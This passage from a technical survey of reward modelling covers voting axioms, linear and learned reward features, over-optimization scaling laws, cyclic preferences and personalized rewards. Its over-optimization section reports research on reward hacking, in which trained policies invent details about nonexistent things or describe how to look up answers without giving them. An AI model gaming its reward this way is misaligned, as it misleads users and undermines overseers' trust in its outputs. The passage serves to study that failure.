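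In their construction, two voters care only about the first feature, x, and one cares only about the second, y. There are D(D + 1) + 2 candidates, and the voters disagree about every pair except one. Hollender and Kraiczy start from the limiting case where the two candidates in that pair coincide at (0, 0). They position the others so that the reward −x − y gives every candidate exactly the value it would have in an unrestricted fit, and no other polynomial of degree at most D does so. They then move one of the two candidates at (0, 0) to (δ, δ). All three voters prefer it to the one still at (0, 0), but for small δ its fitted reward is about 2δ lower.

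This takes 8 candidates for D = 2 and 112 for D = 10. On any given set of candidates, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each its own reward, and the Borda result then applies. The theorem therefore rules out a single degree that works for all data, but a high degree may still work for a particular data set.

Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and a linear function. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for every fixed width of at least two units, with suitable limits on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers with a fixed architecture.

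### Evenly spread comparisons

Changing the data can help where a richer model does not. Hollender and Kraiczy return to linear rewards and consider an idealized data set in which the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. They prove that a broad class of losses then satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs outside the data, if at least two voters' weights point in different directions. For a given length of θ, each voter's loss depends only on the angle between θ and that voter's weights. If θ gets a unanimous preference wrong, it can be turned towards all the voters' weights at once, which lowers every voter's loss.

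For the Bradley–Terry loss, we can calculate the direction of θ exactly. Let z be the reward difference and s = ±1 the voter's choice. The loss is

ln(1 + e^{−sz}) = ln(2 cosh(z/2)) − sz/2.

Averaged over all directions, the first term depends only on the length of θ. The second is proportional to the inner product of θ with the voter's weights, scaled to length 1. The fitted weights therefore point in the direction of the average of these scaled weights. In the example this average is

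(2/3)·(0.71, 0.71) + (1/3)·(−1, 0) = (0.14, 0.47).

The response at (−0.5, 1), which both groups like, now has a positive reward.

Majority consistency still fails, because changing the features by (1, −0.5) benefits the first group, which is the majority, but lowers the fitted reward. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable here. It would require the reward to use exactly the first group's weights when that group has just over half of the votes, and to switch entirely to the second group's weights when the first group's share falls just below half. They suggest that a compromise between the two sets of weights would be preferable in many applications.

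Spreading the directions of the feature differences evenly is not enough if their lengths vary. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with two groups of voters, and they completed its proof with the help of GPT-6. The lengths are easy to equalize by rescaling each feature difference before computing the loss, but evening out the directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

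Estimating the voters' weights directly would also give an average. This is impossible with one comparison per person, because an indifferent population and an evenly divided one can give the same answers. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how the weights are distributed in the population.

### Fewer violations on real rankings

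*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, October 2026) drops the assumption that every voter's ranking is feasible. Its algorithm starts with all pairs on which a majority agrees and removes enough of them to break any cycles, keeping every unanimous pair. It then gives each candidate c in the data a correction s_c, so that c's reward is θᵀx_c + s_c. With these corrections, both conditions can always hold.

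New responses have no correction, so only θ is useful in deployment. The algorithm therefore solves a linear program that minimizes

Σ|s_c| + λ Σ max(0, η − θᵀ(x_a − x_b)),

where the second sum runs over the remaining pairs in which a should rank above b. The constraints require the corrected reward of a to exceed that of b by at least η and limit each weight to between −1 and 1. The first term keeps the corrections small, and the second penalizes θ for pairs it does not separate by η on its own. Minimizing the number of reversed pairs exactly would require an integer program, which is much harder to solve.

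The test data come from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic of public debate. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 questions with 2,000 statements, and represented each question and statement by 768 features from a fixed text-embedding model. They repeated the test with four smaller feature sets, ranging from 150 to 500 features. The table gives the percentage of pairs that θ alone reversed with 768, 500 and 150 features.

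| Features | Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | Linear program | 0.44 | 1.72 | 1.39 |
| 768 | Bradley–Terry | 2.24 | 22.71 | 17.51 |
| 500 | Linear program | 5.07 | 16.12 | 13.31 |
| 500 | Bradley–Terry | 3.34 | 26.35 | 20.50 |
| 150 | Linear program | 9.26 | 28.17 | 23.48 |
| 150 | Bradley–Terry | 8.34 | 31.40 | 25.71 |

With all 768 features, the linear program reverses far fewer pairs of both kinds than Bradley–Terry, and it took 12 minutes instead of 50. With fewer features, its overall advantage shrinks, and Bradley–Terry reverses fewer unanimous pairs. Bradley–Terry can reverse fewer of these because its loss counts every vote, whereas the linear program penalizes an error on a unanimous pair no more than one on a narrow majority.

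These percentages measure how well each method fits the rankings it was trained on. Four statements per question give at most 3,000 pairs, so a model with 768 weights can fit most of them and still predict new ones poorly. The comparison may also disadvantage Bradley–Terry. Its weights were limited to ±1, as in the linear program. This limit matters little to the linear program with η = 10⁻⁵, but it can keep the logistic loss from reaching its unrestricted minimum. The optimizer also stopped after at most 100 iterations.

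### Limits for deployed reward models

Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and offer the model as a way to understand and compare methods, not to outperform existing RLHF. In practice, people give a few comparisons each, not complete rankings. This strengthens the negative theorem, which holds even with complete rankings, but makes leximax Copeland harder to use, because a developer would have to estimate from samples which pairs are unanimous and which candidate most people prefer in each of the other pairs.

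Halpern and colleagues say the linear reward with fixed features is convenient to analyze but only a special case, since developers often train the features too. They also consider unanimity unlikely in practice, but they study it because a method that violates it ignores the strongest possible agreement among voters. In the Habermas Machine data, the percentages in the table imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, but only five people ranked each set of statements.

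Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity is more relevant when the voters are a few written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model uses such principles to compare responses. Violating unanimity would then mean giving a response a higher reward than another that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful. Their analysis assumes that each principle corresponds to a single direction in the embedding space, which they call a simplification.

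## When human utility is not linear in the reward model's features

A linear reward can fail even with only one person to satisfy, because that person's utility may not be a weighted sum of the model's features. Suppose an option is a number x between 0 and 3, such as the dose of a drug, with true utility x − x²/2, and the recorded comparisons involve only options between 0 and 0.5. A line with slope 0.75 stays within about 0.02 of the true utility in this range and ranks every pair of options there correctly. But the line keeps rising with x, so the learner recommends x = 3, which has a utility of −1.5, while the best choice, x = 1, has a utility of 0.5.

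More comparisons from the same range would only confirm the slope. Pessimism does not help either, because the ellipsoid shrinks around 0.75 and every slope in it favours x = 3.

Adding x² as a second feature fixes the model, because this utility is linear in x and x². Estimating the new weight takes more data, because x and x² increase almost together between 0 and 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 580,000 comparisons of random pairs from this range, but about 560 if the pairs come from the whole range of 0 to 3.

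The harder problem is knowing that x² belongs in the model. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) addresses this for robots and simulated driving, where engineers write features by hand and may miss something that people care about. It uses comparisons to train a neural network that adds nonlinear features, but it can find only features that affect the recorded choices.

### Attributes left out of the reward

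The missing feature may be a whole aspect of the outcome, such as the accuracy of an answer. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an agent whose reward depends on only some of the attributes that a person values. The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so the agent can reach a state s only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound.

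If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there, because otherwise the agent could give up a little more of one and use the freed resources to increase its reward. The main theorem gives the condition under which this is disastrous. For every utility level u, the set of reachable states with utility at least u must be compact, which here means bounded. Pushing any attribute far enough then makes the state unreachable or brings its utility below u. Under this condition, optimizing the incomplete reward eventually brings utility to or below any given level, provided some omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. This holds for every continuous reward that increases with the attributes it includes, so making the reward nonlinear does not help.

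Human utility is typically nonlinear because of diminishing returns. Suppose two attributes satisfy s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0, utility is −e^{−s₁} − e^{−s₂}, and the agent's reward is s₁ alone. The agent starts at (−1, 1), where utility is −3.1. As it raises s₁ by lowering s₂, utility first rises to −2 at (0, 0) and then falls to −20 at (3, −3). But if s₂ cannot go below −0.5, the agent stops at (0.5, −0.5), where utility is −2.3, higher than at the start.

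If U and C are both linear, the condition always fails, because two half-spaces never enclose a bounded region. Leaving an attribute out of the reward can then be harmless. With U = 2s₁ + s₂ and the same limit on resources, an agent rewarded for s₁ alone raises utility by 1 with every unit it shifts from s₂ to s₁. An agent rewarded for s₂ alone shifts units the other way and lowers utility by 1 each time. Optimizing a linear proxy in this setting therefore helps or hurts from the start, but with diminishing returns it can raise utility at first and lower it later.

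Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommender system that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. A system rewarded only for the first two ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others. Its utility is 14.1, compared with 20 for an even split among all four. The loss is bounded because the theorem assumes a constraint function that always increases with each attribute, while a sum of squares does so only above zero.

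They propose two remedies. The agent can hold constant the attributes that the reward omits, so that every gain in reward is a gain in utility. Or the person can keep replacing the reward, each time including the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Both remedies require information about the omitted attributes, and the second also requires an agent that does not waste resources.

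The opposite mistake is to reward something that is useful only as a means. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate goal and a large one for the real goal. After reaching the real goal, the agent has to spend a long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward is higher if it stays at the intermediate goal forever.

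### Features trained on the same comparisons

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for recorded comparisons assumes that φ is fixed before the data arrive, which is not the case when developers train φ on those comparisons. Suppose people answer 20 comparisons at random, and a learner searches a million candidate features, each equally likely to favour either response in each pair. There is a 61% chance that at least one feature agrees with all 20 answers. A reward based on this feature predicts new answers no better than a coin toss, yet it has only one weight, so d = 1 and does not reflect the search through a million features.

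Theorists therefore measure the size of the whole class of models. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses a covering number, as in the proof for LSVI-UCB, and counts two models as close if they have nearly the same loss on every possible comparison. Its error bound depends on the logarithm of this number. The logarithm is at most 14 for a million fixed candidate models. For unrestricted models, the paper's upper limit on the logarithm is proportional to the number of people times the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses, so the error bound is useless without further structure.

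Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive a convergence rate for deep networks that take embeddings as input. They also point out that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several responses, but not to train with a KL penalty.

A reward model's low error on new comparisons from the same source is weak evidence that it will be accurate for a policy that moves away from that source. A network flexible enough to match x − x²/2 for x up to 0.5 can take any value at x = 3. Known linear features let a learner extrapolate, and in Zhu and colleagues' counterexample these features determined the value of a response that no one had compared. With trained features, the data no longer determine which new responses resemble the old ones, and small errors on the data can again become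 large elsewhere.

High accuracy also does not show that a model uses the right features. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write a critique before choosing a response. It reports that 20% to 30% of their correct choices came with a flawed critique.

### Measuring over-optimization

Asking people to judge a policy at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model that defines true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models on these labels. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold reward.

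They measured the distance d from the initial policy as the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 1/2, the first formula is d − d²/2, the utility in the opening example. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

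For the true reward to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse where the proxy reward is high. Random errors alone would not cause a fall, because if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise, the expected true reward is a fixed fraction of the proxy reward, with both measured from their means. When the true reward and the noise have equal variances, the expected true reward rises by half as much as the proxy reward. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a proxy that reverses the order of only the best responses looks acceptable at small KL divergence, but performance collapses as the divergence grows.

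Rare responses can have the same effect. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives two responses a probability of 49% each and a third a probability of 2%. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious score. It ranks the first two responses correctly, so it looks informative on ordinary samples. But it ranks the third, least acceptable response above both, so optimization moves probability to that response.

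Measurements from October 2026 show a plateau instead of a fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models for 600 steps with a KL penalty. Their gold reward was the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models. They put all rewards on a common scale and calculated what share of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. They also asked factual questions, some about nonexistent studies, laws and towns.

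| Policy | Proxy reward model | Unmatched share of gain | Ordinary questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

Truth is an attribute that the proxies omit. Answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion received about the same proxy reward as answers that did not, but their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The effect of training depended on what each proxy rewarded instead. The Qwen proxy gave higher rewards to confident details, and its policies invented more of them. The Llama proxy gave higher rewards to displays of diligence, and its policies learned to explain how to look up an answer without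 giving it. Agreement with wrong suggestions hardly changed, because neither proxy rewarded it.

Ordinary noise would also produce some unmatched gain. On a common scale, a proxy with a 0.7 correlation to the gold reward would leave 30% of its gain unmatched. Such noise would keep this share constant, but in one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted like early stopping.

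More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the values of responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. They prove that M comparisons and a KL divergence of K allow a gain of at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the probability that a response is relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by about σ√(2 log N).

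In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled M pairs, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms fit almost equally well. If the peak is proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 40%.

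The theory assumes that a comparison provides no information about any other response. With a linear reward and known features, by contrast, d well-estimated weights determine the value of every response. The experiments fall between these two cases. They tested the proxies on new prompts, where any gain comes from generalization. The theory leaves generalization out, so the derivation doesn't fully explain why the formula fits as well as it does.

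Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model slows over-optimization, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the benefit shrinks with each round.

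### Reliable choices and important ones

Even with perfect features, the Bradley–Terry model may get the size of a reward gap wrong, because it infers that size from how often people choose the better response. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The frequencies are the same, but the difference in medical advice matters far more.

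Suppose people prefer the better response with probability σ(k × gap), where σ is the logistic function and k measures how easy the difference is to notice. The numbers below are invented.

| Flaw in the worse response | True gap | k | Prefer the better response | Gap inferred by Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious spelling error | 0.1 | 40 | 98% | 4 |
| Obviously dangerous advice | 4 | 1 | 98% | 4 |
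| Subtle error in a dose | 4 | 0.05 | 55% | 0.2 |

Comparisons determine only the product of k and the gap. If k is the same for all pairs, it just changes the units of the reward. Liu and colleagues describe models in which k varies between annotators or types of prompt. If k can differ freely for each pair, choices alone cannot separate it from the gap.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm can always find the best policy from noise-free comparisons. Suppose one policy is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a poem. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm picks the same policy for both, which is the wrong policy for one of them. The theorem does not cover noisy choices, whose frequencies could reveal how strongly each developer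 prefers one response to another if the Bradley–Terry model were correct. The argument against that model relies on examples like the spelling error.

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five annotators judged more than 25,000 pairs and said each pair took 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A modified form of DPO then fits reward differences to the stated amounts by least squares.

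The most direct test used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which policy they preferred overall. In 401 trials, training on payments selected the preferred policy 90% of the time, and ordinary DPO did so 83% of the time. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, training on payments selected it 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

Full training of a 7-billion-parameter model gave weaker results:

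| Measure | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As intended, training on payments improved choices where more was at stake and worsened choices about style. However, both models chose the preferred response only about half the time. In another experiment, the average true reward was 50% higher than with DPO, but a reward model supplied the exact differences in reward between responses, so the experiment does not test whether people can state those differences.

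Whitfill and Slocum also cite the distribution of stated payments as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because the distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve. But the model describes the noise in choices about a given pair, and it allows any distribution of utility gaps across pairs. Their own method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person and that people say truthfully what they would pay, although no one has to pay.

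### Preferences that form a cycle

Some preferences do not fit any reward function. Suppose a person scores three responses on accuracy, brevity and tone, and of any two responses prefers the one that scores higher on at least two of these criteria. The person may then prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, which no assignment of rewards can reproduce.

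| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If a person prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function r, linear or not, can represent those preferences, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If the person makes each of these choices 90% of the time, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair.

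The general preference model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), gives each response a vector instead of a number. In two dimensions, the log-odds of preferring a response with vector v to one with vector v′ are

s = v₁v₂′ − v₂v₁′,

which equals the product of their lengths times the sine of the angle from v to v′. Swapping the responses reverses the sign. Three vectors of length 1.6, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the 90% cycle. If every vector has the form (r, 1), then s = r − r′, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

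Two dimensions cannot also represent a fourth response that beats A, B and C, because a vector beats only those within the half-turn after it, and vectors within a half-turn never form a cycle. More dimensions solve this for some cycles, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle cannot be represented together with a response that beats all its members. They therefore add an ordinary reward difference r − r′ to the cyclic score, so that a response with a high enough r beats every member of any cycle.

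The reward and the cyclic part are fully separate only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise, the cyclic score against an average opponent acts as another reward. In one of Huang and colleagues' trained models, the vectors had length 1 and averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part also contained some of the overall ranking.

The gains on real data are small. On RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four responses, average accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B was 70.10% for Bradley–Terry, 70.08% for the best general preference model and 70.95% for the combination. Removing a constraint on vector length that was meant to help raised the accuracy of a larger version from 70.67% to 71.25%, so differences of this size may reflect minor design choices. The combination learned cycles faster and more accurately than the general preference model, but Huang and colleagues constructed these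 cycles from ratings on several criteria. The benchmark results do not show how common cycles are in people's choices.

A cycle also changes the goal, since no response is best. Huang and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, this policy picks A, B and C with equal probability. Their model still assumes a fixed preference probability for each pair, and that probability may not reflect how much the person cares.

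### Personal weights over shared features

Barreto and colleagues combine trained features with a linear reward for each person:

r_h(x, y) = w_hᵀφ(x, y).

They train φ and the weights w_h together on comparisons labelled with the person who made them. For a new person, they freeze φ and estimate only w_h, which is again logistic regression. 10 to 30 comparisons can be enough for a useful fit.

In the main experiment, simulated people liked or disliked each of 13 computed features, such as the length of a response or its number of adverbs. The reward model did not receive these features and had to learn its own. With 32 learned features and 10 comparisons from each new person, it predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. Keeping the features of an ordinary reward model and refitting only its last layer did no better than giving everyone the same reward. The frozen-feature assumption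 may therefore fail when people disagree. If half the people like long responses and half dislike them, pooled comparisons provide little signal for learning to represent length. If the features omit it, no later choice of weights can recover it.

Their error bound also shows why data from many people matter. More comparisons per person reduce only part of the error, and the rest shrinks only as the number of people grows. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each person provides one.

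The simulated people had exactly linear utilities and never made mistakes. Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models in place of people, holding out one at a time. Their method matched or beat the same two alternatives in most cases. The method relies on the Bradley–Terry model and assumes that a new person's utility is linear in features learned from others. If no one in the training data objected to high doses, φ may lack a feature like x², and fitting new weights for the new person cannot add one.
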